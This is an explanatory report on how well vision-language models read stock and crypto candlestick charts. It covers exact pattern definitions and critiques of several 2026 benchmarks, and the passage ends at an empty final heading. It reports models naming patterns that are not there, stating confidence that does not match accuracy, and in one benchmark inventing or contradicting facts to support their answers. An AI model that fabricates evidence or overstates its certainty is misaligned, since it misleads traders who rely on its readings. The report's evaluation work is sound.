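# How reliably language models read charts: patterns that are not there and overconfident claims about trends

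## Chart patterns and how a model can misread them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all accept images, and people use them to read many kinds of charts, including price charts. Given a chart of a share's price history, such a model will describe the trend and often name a pattern that traders look for, such as a "double bottom" or a "head-and-shoulders". Sometimes the chart does not contain the pattern, but the model's explanation can be just as fluent and its stated confidence just as high as when it does.

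The named patterns come from technical analysis, or charting, the practice of forecasting prices from past prices and trading volumes. Economists have long argued over whether it works, but that is a separate question from whether a model reads a chart correctly. The patterns are useful for studying VLMs because some have definitions exact enough to check against the price data. If a model reports two lows at the same level, for example, anyone with the prices can compare them. Most of the direct evidence on named patterns dates from 2026, and newer models have already replaced many of those tested.

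### What the chart shows and what the model receives

A candlestick chart summarises each trading period (a day, an hour, five minutes) as one candle. The thick part, or body, runs from the opening price to the closing price. Thin lines above and below it, the wicks, reach to the highest and lowest prices. A share that opens at 100, drops to 97, climbs to 105 and closes at 104 has a body from 100 to 104, a lower wick down to 97 and a short upper wick to 105. A green or hollow body usually means the price rose, and a red or filled one that it fell, though charting software lets users change this. Many charts also show trading volume as a row of bars along the bottom.

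A chart of daily prices over half a year has about 125 candles. Traders also have names for short runs of candles, but a head-and-shoulders or a double bottom is a larger shape that dozens of candles form over weeks or months.

A VLM given only an image of a chart does not receive the underlying numbers. In the most common design, software cuts the image into a grid of small squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then mixes the vectors so that each also carries some information about the rest of the image. Another network, usually smaller, converts the results into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the question as one sequence and produces its answer one word fragment at a time, based on how probable each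 fragment is given everything before it. Companies publish few details about the designs of their commercial models.

Nothing in this process requires the model to find two troughs, read off their heights and compare them. Training may have produced something inside the network that does roughly that job. Or the words "double bottom" may simply be a likely thing to write about a chart with a dip in it. The answer reads the same either way. (A patch can also be wider than a candle, which matters for fine detail.)

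### Two patterns, exactly defined

Osler (1998), in *Identifying Noise Traders*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, consulted eight trading manuals and found almost no disagreement about what a head-and-shoulders pattern is. The price makes three peaks, and the middle one, the head, is higher than the two shoulders. A line through the two troughs between the peaks is the neckline. The manuals treat the pattern as confirmed, and advise betting on a further fall, only when the price drops through the extension of the neckline after the third peak. The pattern is supposed to mark the end of a rise. Its inverse, which has three troughs with the middle one lowest, is supposed to mark the end of a decline.

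In a double bottom, the price falls to a low, recovers, falls again to about the same low and then rises. Chartists take this as a sign that the decline is over.

A computer program needs an exact definition of "about the same", which manuals written for the human eye can leave open. *Foundations of Technical Analysis* (Lo, Mamaysky and Wang, 2000) turned ten popular patterns into rules that a program can apply to a list of daily prices. The procedure smooths the prices, finds the peaks and troughs, and then tests their heights and spacing.

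Smoothing comes first because raw prices wiggle. A program that counted every day higher than its two neighbours as a peak would find far too many, and the resulting patterns would not look like anything a chartist recognises. So the program replaces each day's price with a weighted average of the prices around it:

m(t) = Σ K(t − s) · P(s) / Σ K(t − s), with K(u) = exp(−u² / 2h²)

Here P(s) is the price on day s, both sums run over the days in the window under study, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. With h at two days, a price two days away gets 61 percent of the weight of the day's own price, and a price six days away gets about 1 percent. A larger h gives a smoother curve with fewer peaks.

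The choice of h determines which bumps remain, and even in the strictest rule in the field, that choice depends partly on human judgement. Lo and colleagues began with a standard statistical method for choosing h, but the professional technical analysts who saw the curves all found them too smooth. After some trial and error, Lo and colleagues settled on 0.3 times the value that method gave, which they call an ad hoc solution.

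Next the program looks for the days on which the smoothed curve stops rising and starts to fall, or the reverse. It goes back to the actual prices within a day of each turning point and takes the true high or low there. The result is a sequence of alternating peaks and troughs, E1, E2, E3 and so on. Five in a row form a head-and-shoulders if:

- E1 is a peak (which makes E3 and E5 peaks, and E2 and E4 troughs);
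- E3 is higher than both E1 and E5;
- E1 and E5 are each within 1.5 percent of their average;
- E2 and E4 are each within 1.5 percent of their average.

A chart with peaks at 110, 120 and 112 and troughs at 104 and 105 qualifies as a head-and-shoulders. The shoulders average 111, and each is 1 away from that average, within the tolerance of 1.67. The troughs are also within their tolerance. If the right shoulder is at 115 instead, the average becomes 112.5 and each shoulder is 2.5 away, which exceeds the new tolerance of 1.69. The chart then no longer qualifies, even though it still has three peaks with the tallest in the middle.

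To detect a double bottom, the program starts at a trough, E1, and finds the lowest later turning point in the window. Each of the two lows must be within 1.5 percent of their average, and they must be more than 22 trading days, about a month, apart.

Troughs at 100 and 102 are close enough in height for a double bottom, because each is 1 away from their average of 101 and the tolerance is 1.5 percent of that average, or about 1.5. They count as a double bottom if they are 25 trading days apart, but not if they are only 15 apart. Troughs at 100 and 104 fail regardless of spacing, because each is 2 away from their average of 102 and the tolerance is 1.53. If the first trough is at 100, the second can be no higher than about 103.

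These rules are narrower than ordinary usage in some ways and looser in others. The program slides a window of 38 trading days along the price series and requires the final turning point to fall on day 35, so it can detect only double bottoms whose lows are roughly five to seven weeks apart. It misses a double bottom half a year across, which a chartist might well point out. The head-and-shoulders rule is looser because it does not require a rise beforehand or a fall through the neckline afterwards, both of which are important in the manuals. Lo and colleagues concede that analysts may find the definitions a poor approximation to what a trained eye picks out. Several professionals who looked at sample output thought it matched human judgement, though Lo and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal.

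### The same shapes in random prices

These rules make it possible to measure how often the shapes appear in prices where they cannot mean anything. Lo and colleagues ran their program on American share prices from 1962 to 1996, using 50 stocks drawn at random from the New York and American stock exchanges (NYSE and AMEX) for each of seven five-year periods. For each stock, they also simulated a price series with the same average return and volatility, and ran the program on that series. The simulation used geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of random prices in which each percentage move is independent of all earlier ones.

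| Pattern | Real prices | Simulated random prices |
|---|---|---|
| Head-and-shoulders | 1,611 | 577 |
| Inverse head-and-shoulders | 1,654 | 578 |
| Double top | 2,076 | 535 |
| Double bottom | 2,075 | 574 |
| Rectangle top (level peaks, level troughs) | 1,482 | 122 |
| Rectangle bottom | 1,616 | 113 |
| Triangle top (swings that narrow) | 1,294 | 1,049 |
| Triangle bottom | 1,193 | 1,176 |
| Broadening top (swings that widen) | 725 | 1,227 |
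| Broadening bottom | 748 | 1,028 |

The simulated prices contained almost 7,000 patterns, including 574 double bottoms. Each double bottom met the definition, with two lows at the right heights and the right distance apart. But none of them helped predict what the price would do next, because the simulation draws each move without regard to the past. A model could therefore correctly identify a double bottom in one of these charts and still be wrong to say that it made a rally more likely.

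It would be a mistake to conclude that the patterns in real prices are only noise of this kind. Real prices held nearly three times as many head-and-shoulders as the simulation and more than three times as many double bottoms, but fewer broadening patterns, so real markets plainly do not behave like this simple random process. (The simulated column is a single run, and the study warns against leaning on it too hard.)

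The study also compared the distribution of returns after each pattern with that of ordinary returns, using the one-day return that began three days after the pattern was complete. On the NYSE and AMEX, the two distributions differed for seven of the ten patterns. Double bottoms were among the exceptions. If they made no difference to returns, a gap as large as the observed one would still arise by chance about one time in six. In a separate Nasdaq sample, returns differed after all ten patterns.

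A chart pattern can give information about the spread of returns without indicating their direction. After a head-and-shoulders on the NYSE and AMEX, the standard deviation of returns was about 13 percent below its usual level, so part of the information in the pattern was that the next move would be smaller than usual. Lo and colleagues point out that a pattern can be informative in this way and still not support a profitable trading strategy.

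Studies disagree about whether the head-and-shoulders pattern predicts price direction and whether trading on it is profitable. Osler followed 100 American firms over more than 31 years and found that trading volume jumped on the days when the price crossed the neckline, by an average of 11 percent of a normal day's volume. People were evidently acting on the signal, but they did not make money from it. Bender, Osler and Simon (2013), in *Noise Trading and Illusory Correlations in US Equity Markets*, again found a substantial rise in volume around the pattern and no profitable prediction of direction. They attributed the trading to illusory correlation, the well-documented tendency to perceive a link between unrelated things. Savin, Weller and Zvingelis (2007), however, adapted the smoothing method of Lo and colleagues and found that trading rules based on the pattern earned significant excess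 returns in American shares, even after adjusting for risk. Whether the pattern predicts a fall in price therefore remains disputed. Evidence that the pattern is there, that returns afterwards are unusual, or that the price will fall does not establish the other two claims.

### Four claims in one answer

A VLM's answer about a chart tends to combine different kinds of claims. For example, a reply might read, "The share has been in a downtrend. It has now formed a double bottom, and a rally is likely. Confidence in this reading is 85 percent." Each of these four claims needs its own kind of check.

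Measuring the prices already on the chart against a definition settles whether the double bottom is there. The downtrend is also a description of the chart, but a much easier one to get right. A reader can see it from the overall slope without looking at a single trough, so a correct remark about the trend is no evidence for the double bottom. The rally is a forecast, which only later prices can test. They test it weakly, since a random guess between "up" and "down" is right about half the time. Whether the forecast comes true has no bearing on whether the chart contains a double bottom.

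The 85 percent is a claim about the answer itself, and no single chart can prove it right or wrong. It is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the shape or to the rally. On one of the simulated charts, a model could justifiably be almost certain of the double bottom, but it would have no reason to give a probability far from 50 percent for the direction of the next move.

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, for candlestick charts. Its prompts ask a model to fill in separate fields for a direction (bullish for up, bearish for down, or uncertain), a probability that the price will rise, whether it declines to answer, labels for what it sees, and the regions of the chart it relies on. Wang also offers a working definition of chart understanding that does not depend on whether technical analysis makes money. Under this definition,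 a model should not express certainty about direction when the future is independent of the chart. If someone edits only a relevant detail, the model's answer should change in the way the charting rule implies. The regions it cites as evidence should also affect its answer more than other regions do.

A *hallucinated pattern* is one that a model reports although the chart does not meet the pattern's definition. Some cases depend on which definition is used. If a double bottom requires two troughs within 1.5 percent of each other, a model that finds one in troughs at 100 and 104 has hallucinated it, but a chartist who uses a looser definition might agree with the model. Reporting three level troughs on a chart that climbs steadily is a hallucination under any definition. An error rate that combines the two kinds of case is hard to interpret.

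*Ground truth* is the label a test scores an answer against, together with the rule or person that set it. The label can come from a program like the one from 2000, an expert who marks up charts by hand, or the later course of the price, and these can disagree on the same chart. Later prices are an especially poor ground truth for shapes. If a test marks "double bottom" wrong because the share kept falling, it is scoring the answer as a forecast instead of checking whether the shape is on the chart.

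*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model states 90 percent confidence in each of 100 pattern readings and 90 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A model can be well calibrated without being very accurate. If it is right on 60 charts in 100 and states 60 percent confidence in each reading, its user knows how often to expect errors.

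*Abstention* means declining to name a pattern or a direction when the chart does not support one. It also applies to each claim separately. If random prices form a clean double bottom, the model should name the shape but abstain on the direction. A test that rewards abstention must also penalize doing it too often, because a model that answered "no clear pattern" to every chart would never hallucinate one but would be useless. A fair test therefore needs charts that contain the pattern as well as charts that do not.

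### Chatbots and retail trading

Errors of this kind matter more if people trade on what chatbots tell them, and there is some evidence that they do. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 complete ChatGPT outages during American stock market hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. It compares trading by retail investors (private individuals) during each outage with trading in the same stocks at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. Retail volume was 5.6 percent lower during the outages, and the number of retail trades was 6.3 percent lower. A placebo test that dated each outage a day early found no significant drop. Some investors may have switched to another chatbot, so the true dependence could be larger. But because the data contain no prompts or answers, the study cannot show how many of the investors who stopped trading,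 if any, had uploaded a chart. They might have been asking about company news, an earnings report or how to place an order.

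## Tests that ask a model to name the pattern

In a naming test, researchers show a model a chart, ask which pattern is on it, and compare the answer with a label from another source. Only one published test appears to have done this with commercial VLMs and the traditional pattern names. It dates from April 2026, and its main result is one correct name in 215 attempts. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, mainly because most of the charts seem to have had no pattern label to match.

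### One correct name in 215 calls

*Stop Using Vision LLMs to Read Trading Charts* (Antonov, 2026) describes a trial at a service that sells cryptocurrency trading recommendations. The service works from text and numbers, and its team was considering adding a component that would look at charts. Antonov took a list of 16 pattern names from QuantHarness (then called QuantAgent), a trading system built on language models. The trial tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview from Google. Both companies have since released newer models.

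In most calls, the main chart was a 1,200 by 700 pixel image showing eight days of prices as 48 four-hour candles. Many calls added a second chart with 45 daily candles. Dashed lines marked prices at which earlier moves had stopped, and a title gave the coin and the date. The prompt's instructions were to name any listed pattern and give a direction ("long" for a rise, "short" for a fall, or "neutral") and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the chart had no recognisable shape, the model was to return an empty list.

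Antonov switched off extended reasoning, the working-out that many models can do before they answer, to measure what patterns the models could detect without it. The results therefore may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

| Round | Charts | Models | Calls | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example patterns | 5 | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 1 |
| Four chart layouts | 10 | Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 |
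| Past trades | 40 | Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 |
| Past trades | 40 | Opus 4.7 | 40 | 0 |

Sonnet gave the only correct answer, "V-shaped Reversal," for a Bitcoin chart showing the tariff sell-off in April 2025 and the quick recovery. The chart's title included the coin and the date, so news reports in Sonnet's training data may have helped it.

### Which charts had a label

Antonov's preprint, *Empirical Audit of Frontier Vision-Language Models for Candlestick-Chart Pattern Recognition* (2026), describes pattern labels for only five charts: a V-shaped reversal in Bitcoin, a double bottom in Solana, a falling wedge in Ethereum, a bearish flag in Dogecoin and an ascending triangle in Chainlink. The 40 charts in the later rounds were past recommendations by the service. Each came with the side of the trade and a record of whether it made money, but the description of the method does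 not mention pattern labels for these charts, and without a label, a model's name for a pattern cannot be marked correct. The abstract likewise refers to "curated ground-truth patterns" for the five charts and verified trades for the 40.

The zeros suggest missing labels. Guessing blindly among 16 names 200 times should produce about 12 correct answers, and the chance of getting none is (15/16)^200, or roughly one in 400,000. This estimate is rough because several models saw the same charts and any of them could decline to answer. Still, even a very poor chart reader would be unlikely to miss 200 times in a row if every chart had a correct name to choose.

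Another possibility is that the labels existed and most were "no pattern". The right answer would then have been an empty list, but Antonov does not report how often the models returned one. At least nine of the 215 calls produced no readable answer, and the headline includes those among the wrong names too.

The usable result may therefore be 1 of 15, about what guessing would give (15/16, or 0.94 hits). But 15 answers are too few to show that the models were only guessing, because one hit in 15 is compatible with any true accuracy between about 1 and 30 percent (the method is worked through below).

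The five labels are also questionable. The Chainlink chart is labelled as a rising pattern but shows a falling channel with successively lower highs. Several models called it "short", mostly naming it a "Bearish Flag", and Antonov concedes they were probably right. Without that chart, the count is 1 of 12. An automatic process produced the wrong label, which is a reason to doubt the other four.

The second round may have reused some of these charts. Antonov quotes an answer from Gemini about the Dogecoin chart in a layout from that round, which pairs four-hour with daily candles. If all five charts were among the ten, up to 40 more answers had a label, and the result could be as low as 1 of 55. Guessing would give three or four hits in 55 on average, and one or none about one time in seven, so even that result would not show that the models did worse than chance.

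The Dogecoin answers are informative even without a trustworthy label. Gemini named a falling wedge and answered "long", with a confidence of 0.48, when it saw only the four-hour candles. When it saw the daily chart as well, it named a descending triangle and answered "short". The prompt's instructions were to take the pattern from the four-hour chart and use the daily one only as a check, so the name should not have changed. A falling wedge slopes down along both edges, while a descending triangle has a flat lower edge, so the two names can hardly both be right. Haiku called the same chart a rectangle. This is a single chart, and the models ran at their default settings, which include some randomness, so Gemini might have changed its answer even without the daily chart.

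### What the direction score measured

Antonov also scored the direction that each model gave for the 40 past trades. The service had bet on a rise in half of them (long trades) and on a fall in the other half (short trades). Half of the 40 trades won, meaning that the price reached the target for taking a profit. The other half lost because the price first moved far enough the other way to trigger an exit.

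| Model | Direction matched the trade | Share | 95 percent interval | Long trades matched | Short trades matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 19 of 37 | 51.4% | 35.9–66.6% | 10 of 17 | 9 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19 of 37 | 51.4% | 35.9–66.6% | 17 of 17 | 2 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 20 of 35 | 57.1% | 40.9–72.0% | 14 of 17 | 6 of 18 |

The intervals come from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a model's true rate of matching is p, the share it matches on n charts will typically miss p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Wilson's interval contains every p for which the observed share p̂ lies within z = 1.96 of these typical misses, the usual cut-off for 95 percent. Solving for p gives the two ends:

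p = [ p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 19 of 37, p̂ is 0.5135 and z²/n is 0.1038. The first two terms add up to 0.5654. The square root is 0.0863, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.1692. Dividing 0.5654 − 0.1692 and 0.5654 + 0.1692 by 1.1038 gives 0.359 and 0.666, the 35.9 and 66.6 percent in the table.

All three intervals contain 50 percent, and Antonov concludes that the models did no better than a coin flip. But intervals this wide also contain 65 percent. A model would have to match 25 of the 37 trades for the lower end of its interval to exceed 50 percent. It would have a four-in-five chance of doing that only if its true match rate were about 73 percent, so the test would probably have missed modest skill.

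A more serious problem is that the score measures agreement with the service, which was wrong about half the trades. A model with perfect foresight would have agreed with the service on the 20 trades that won and disagreed on the 20 that lost, so it would have scored 50 percent. A model that copied every recommendation would have scored 100 percent while being wrong about half the trades. The 51 percent score is therefore no evidence about whether a model can forecast prices, let alone whether it can see a pattern.

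Other figures in the audit come closer to testing forecasting. Of the 19 trades Gemini agreed with, 10 won, and of the 19 Haiku agreed with, 9 won. Their agreement apparently didn't help tell good trades from bad ones, although 19 trades is a small sample.

The reported correlations, −0.09 for Haiku, +0.05 for Gemini and −0.03 for Opus, also concern whether trades won. The results table labels them "conf × winner", and Antonov's summary for the QuantAgent developers, *Warning to practitioners evaluating PatternAgent for production trading* (2026), describes them as relating confidence and correctness, combined, to the outcome of the trade. On that reading, they measure whether confident agreement with a trade went along with the trade winning. Antonov presents them as evidence that the models' confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, but they cannot show whether a model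 that is 80 percent sure of a double bottom is more often right about it than one that is 50 percent sure. They are also imprecise, with an interval for Haiku that runs from −0.40 to +0.24.

The write-up acknowledges that small samples had already misled Antonov once. With ten charts, Gemini matched eight trades in the paired layout, and higher confidence seemed to go with worse results, with a correlation of −0.52. The first draft relied heavily on both findings, but neither held with 40 charts. Even the 40 charts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they cover 25 coins over four days in April 2026, and cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together.

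### Gemini's lean towards "long"

Gemini answered "long" on all 17 long trades and 16 of the 20 short ones, or 33 of 37 in total. On the other four short trades, it answered "neutral" twice and "short" twice. Antonov treats this lean toward "long" as the most damaging result of the audit, but wrongly gives the short-trade count as 18. The chart-by-chart list in the same document shows 16.

Some of it may come from the prompt. Of the 16 names on the list, seven point to a rise (inverse head-and-shoulders, double bottom, rounded bottom, hidden base, falling wedge, ascending triangle and bullish flag). Only three point to a fall (rising wedge, descending triangle and bearish flag), and the rest can go either way. The list omits the ordinary head-and-shoulders and the double top, the two best-known signs that a rise is ending, so a model shown a clean double top had no correct name to choose.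 "Rounded Bottom" appears twice, once alone and once combined with "Rounded Top", which is awkward because the test accepts only exact matches.

The prompt also included two worked examples, one of a textbook bullish flag and one of a messy chart on which the right response was to abstain. The sample output also used "Bullish Flag", with the direction "long" and a confidence of 0.72. On the past trades, Gemini answered "Bullish Flag" most often (12 times), followed by "Rounded Bottom" (8), "Double Bottom" (7) and "V-shaped Reversal" (3). It may have been copying the example, or it may favour bullish names whatever the prompt contains. Rerunning the test with a bearish flag as the example would help distinguish these explanations.

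The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because every model received the same one and Haiku leaned much less towards "long". The charts could also have contributed. If most sloped upwards, a model that answered from the overall slope would usually answer "long", but the audit does not report the slopes. Antonov thinks a better prompt would not change the verdict and mainly blames the way VLMs are built, but the trial did not vary a model's design while keeping everything else fixed.

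### Captions compared with analysts' articles

A test can let the model describe the chart freely, instead of choosing from a list of names, and compare the description with an expert's. *StockGenChaR* (Qiu and Chersoni, 2025) did this with 1,972 charts from ElliottWave-Forecast, a company that publishes technical analysis. Each chart came from an article of 100 to 400 words, which served as the reference text. The company's analysts follow Elliott wave theory, which holds that prices move in repeating cycles of waves, and they mark the waves on their charts with numbers and letters.

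The test used five models from 2023 and early 2024: GPT-4V, Gemini, LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP. Each was prompted to write a text of similar length that covered past movements and predictions and ended with the chartist's opinion of the stock.

All five models scored below 1 percent on BLEU, a standard measure of how many phrases their captions shared with the analysts', but two competent people could also describe the same chart with few phrases in common. On a measure of similar meaning, Gemini scored 73 percent, GPT-4V 71 percent and InstructBLIP 37 percent. A caption about the right stock in the right jargon can score well on that measure even if it gets the direction of the trend wrong.

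Qiu and Chersoni also checked whether the models' captions gave the same outlook as the analysts' articles. A language model trained on financial text classified the last few sentences of each caption and article as positive, negative or neutral. GPT-4V agreed best with the analysts, scoring 38 percent, followed by Gemini at 36 percent. The other three models scored between 32 and 35 percent. Random labels would agree about a third of the time.

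These are poor results, especially since the analysts often draw the price path they expect on the chart. In those cases a model only had to see which way the drawn line went, not make a forecast. But the score can also be low for reasons unrelated to chart reading. The classifier may label a caption neutral because it ends with a reminder about investment risk, and it also makes mistakes. Qiu and Chersoni judged some captions by Gemini and GPT-4V to be faithful to the chart despite their low scores.

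The captions also left out most of the wave labels. The analysts' articles mentioned 27 percent of the labels on a chart, while Gemini's captions mentioned 5 percent, GPT-4V's 4 percent, and the other three models' almost none. The study did not count invented patterns, which are a different error from omitted labels. Its reference texts are one company's opinions, based on a disputed theory, so a model could disagree with them without misreading the chart.

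### Newer models and the test nobody has run

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have asked a current model to name head-and-shoulders or double-bottom patterns on reliably labeled charts. The closest substitute is the benchmark in *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, October 2026). It has 1,200 questions about candlestick charts in 138 types. Five financial experts and 25 graduate students with a background in finance served as annotators. At least two of them answered each question, and an expert settled any disagreement.

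One group of 454 questions is called "financial patterns". Its 52 question types cover small features, such as gaps between one candle and the next, long wicks and new highs. Many are about crossovers of moving averages, which are lines that plot the average closing price over, say, the last five or ten days. None is about larger patterns like a head-and-shoulders or a double bottom. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by general-purpose models working directly from the image.

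| Model | Basic features | Dates and panels | "Financial patterns" | Several steps combined | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.2 | 38.4 | 32.6 | 1.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8 | 41.7 | 21.1 | 5.7 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.2 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2 | 25.2 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 27.4 |

The drop in scores after the first column matters because recognising a named pattern takes more than the basic questions test. Those questions ask for things like the highest point on the chart or the colour of a line, and the best models rarely get them wrong. Comparing the two lows of a double bottom is closer to the tasks in the "dates and panels" group, which include counting the local highs or lows within a given period. No model in the table got even half of that group right.

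Many questions ask for an exact date or number of days, and an answer that is off by one gets no credit. A model could therefore fail many of these questions and still recognise a large, clean double bottom. Some of the multi-step answers from GPT-5.5 and Gemini contained wrong numbers and also broke the required format.

In one answer that Zhang and colleagues inspected by hand, Claude placed a trough near the right edge of the chart when it was actually on the left side. It then concluded that no upward crossover had followed, which would have been reasonable if the trough had been there. A double bottom identified from a misplaced trough would be wrong for the same reason, even if the explanation sounded sensible.

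Zhang and colleagues also measured how often models made up supporting facts. They had another model, GPT-5.6, compare each response with the chart and flag any invented or contradicted claim that supported the answer. It flagged 16.7 percent of the responses from Claude Opus 4.8 and 76.7 percent of those from Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. These rates are probably too low, because they told GPT-5.6 not to flag unclear cases. The rates also depend on how much a model writes, since a bare "2" or "yes" contains no supporting claim to flag, even when it is wrong. Opus 4.8 got about 60 percent of the questions wrong, so most of its wrong answers contained no false supporting claim that GPT-5.6 could identify.

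*AI Trading* (Ntale, 2026) lists much higher average accuracies, between 66 and 81.5 percent, for five language models on ten candlestick patterns. But the table's heading marks the figures as "Simulated / Illustrative Data", so they are not evidence. The headings of the other results tables have the same label. The task as described asks about patterns of one to three candles and gives the models the prices of five candles as text, with no image, so it would not have tested chart reading anyway.

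Researchers already have most of what they would need for a proper naming test. *From Patterns to Predictions* (2025) used a program to apply the ten pattern definitions of Lo and colleagues to the daily prices of 418 large American companies from 2008 to 2021. The program found 2,525 head-and-shoulders patterns and 2,567 inverse ones. Researchers could chart these, along with stretches of price where the program found no pattern, to produce thousands of labelled images with little effort.

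There are also real charts that people have checked by eye. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) drew artificial examples of 11 patterns, used an image-recognition network to find the most similar charts in historical share prices, and kept 50 for each pattern after inspecting them. It used the charts to study what the network responds to and did not ask a language model to name anything. Because the charts were selected from close matches to ideal examples, a test built on them would probably be easier than one built on ordinary charts. *A VLM-Based Framework For Technical Analysis* has a VLM describe charts of American share prices from 2000 to 2024 and then groups similar descriptions, so there are no names to mark right or wrong.

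Labels made by a program would still depend on its settings. Lo and colleagues found more double bottoms than head-and-shoulders patterns. *From Patterns to Predictions*, which smooths the prices differently and covers other companies and years, does not include double bottoms among the patterns with more than 1,000 examples. A fair test would therefore have to score borderline shapes separately.

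## Tests that score chart readings against later prices

Reliable pattern labels are scarce, but later prices are on record for every old chart. Researchers can cut a chart off at a past date, show it to a model, ask for a direction or a return, and compare the answer with what the price did next. Nobody has to label charts by hand, so these tests can include thousands of forecasts. Most of the scores are close to chance, and several of the higher ones are due in large part to how often prices rose in the test period.

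### Seven commercial models on large-company shares

A benchmark from April 2026 tested seven commercial VLMs, all of which now have successors. For each forecast, a model received two candlestick charts of the same share, one with daily candles and one with weekly. Both included trading volume and moving averages. The model had to give the return over the next 30 days as a single number from −0.5 (the price halves) to 1.0 (it doubles), with 0 for an unclear trend. No other text was allowed, so the models never named a pattern or described what they saw.

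The test dates fell between January 2023 and January 2025, and most forecasts concerned the HS300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. For comparison, the researchers trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, on the numerical prices. The published counts of right and wrong forecasts also show how often each model answered "up" and what a model would have scored by answering "down" every time.

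| Model | Forecasts | Answered "up" | Accuracy | Always "down" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,272 | 32.1% | 53.5% | 50.2% | −0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,775 | 42.7% | 52.4% | 52.0% | −0.11 |
| Qwen | 2,386 | 43.1% | 52.3% | 56.3% | −0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4,775 | 26.6% | 51.5% | 52.0% | −0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4,775 | 46.9% | 51.2% | 52.0% | −0.02 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4,775 | 52.9% | 49.6% | 52.0% | +0.10 |
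| GPT-4o | 4,775 | 43.5% | 49.4% | 52.0% | −0.09 |
| XGBoost | 5,152 | 31.3% | 50.9% | 52.1% | −0.33 |

Only Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the rule of always answering "down", and Gemini did so by less than half a point. The two Gemini models also made more than 8,000 forecasts each on the S&P 500. Both were right about 51 percent of the time, while always answering "up" would have scored about 54 percent.

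Sonnet's lead is less certain than it would be if its 3,272 forecasts were independent. They cover only about 11 dates, with about 300 shares per date, and shares in one index tend to rise and fall together. The models with 4,775 forecasts covered about 16 dates and Qwen about eight, so the ranking partly compares models under different market conditions. Qwen's dates, for example, included no day on which more than 70 percent of the shares rose.

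The bias column measures whether a model leans towards one direction. Bias is the share of "up" forecasts minus the share of "down" forecasts, minus the same difference for actual price movements. Haiku answered "up" 26.6 percent of the time and "down" 73.4 percent, a difference of −0.47. Prices rose 48 percent of the time and fell 52 percent, a difference of −0.04, so Haiku's bias is −0.43. A bias beyond 0.40 in either direction counts as strong in the benchmark.

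The researchers treat this as a measure of calibration, but it compares only totals. If half the shares rose and a model got every one wrong, it would still have predicted the right number of rises, so its bias would be zero.

Haiku leaned heavily towards "down" and GPT-5 mini slightly towards "up", although the prompt told every model to avoid bias. One instruction, "No default positive bias", may have pushed some of them towards "down". Both Gemini models leaned slightly down on the Chinese shares and slightly up on the American ones, so a single figure can't describe a model's bias across markets.

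A model that strongly favors one direction can seem good at identifying shares that move that way. On the benchmark, Haiku was best at identifying shares that fell persistently, and GPT-5 mini at identifying those that rose persistently. Haiku caught 73.9 percent of the falls and 27.2 percent of the rises. A program that ignored the charts and answered "down" at random 73.4 percent of the time would do almost as well, catching 73.4 percent of the falls and 26.6 percent of the rises.

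The researchers conclude that most of the models do well only in persistent trends. On ordinary days accuracy was between 50.9 and 52.6 percent, and all the models did better when the market was falling broadly. Most of them answered "down" more often than "up", which would by itself produce part of that improvement. The benchmark also used the whole test period to identify persistently rising or falling shares, so nobody could have known at the time which shares would qualify. A model that extends the recent slope, as GPT-4o tends to do with past returns, will do well on such shares without examining peaks or troughs.

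The benchmark also measured how well the forecasts ordered the shares. It computed the correlation between predicted and actual returns across all the shares on each date, then averaged over dates. Sonnet's average over 11 dates was 0.047, which is smaller than its margin of error because the correlations varied widely between dates, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.090 on the S&P 500 over about 17 dates, roughly three times its standard error. That is the best of ten results, so some luck is likely, but it may reflect a real ability to order shares. Ranking the shares by their recent returns might work as well without any pattern reading.

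According to the benchmark's paper, the models predict five-day returns better than 30-day returns, even though they were asked about 30 days. Its example is Sonnet, with a correlation of 0.047 for five-day returns and 0.042 for 30-day returns. That gap of 0.005 is tiny compared with the variation between dates, and the 30-day correlation was steadier relative to its size. The main results table also lists 0.047 as Sonnet's headline score but marks XGBoost's row "30d", so it may be comparing the language models' fit to five-day returns with XGBoost's fit to 30-day returns.

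The benchmark was meant to isolate the benefit of looking at a chart. It cannot do that by comparing VLMs given charts with XGBoost given numbers, because the models also differ in almost every other way. Giving the same VLM the same prices once as a chart and once as text would be a better test. The researchers acknowledge that they included no tasks on trend patterns or on support and resistance, the price levels at which falls and rises, respectively, tend to stop.

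### Prices the models may remember

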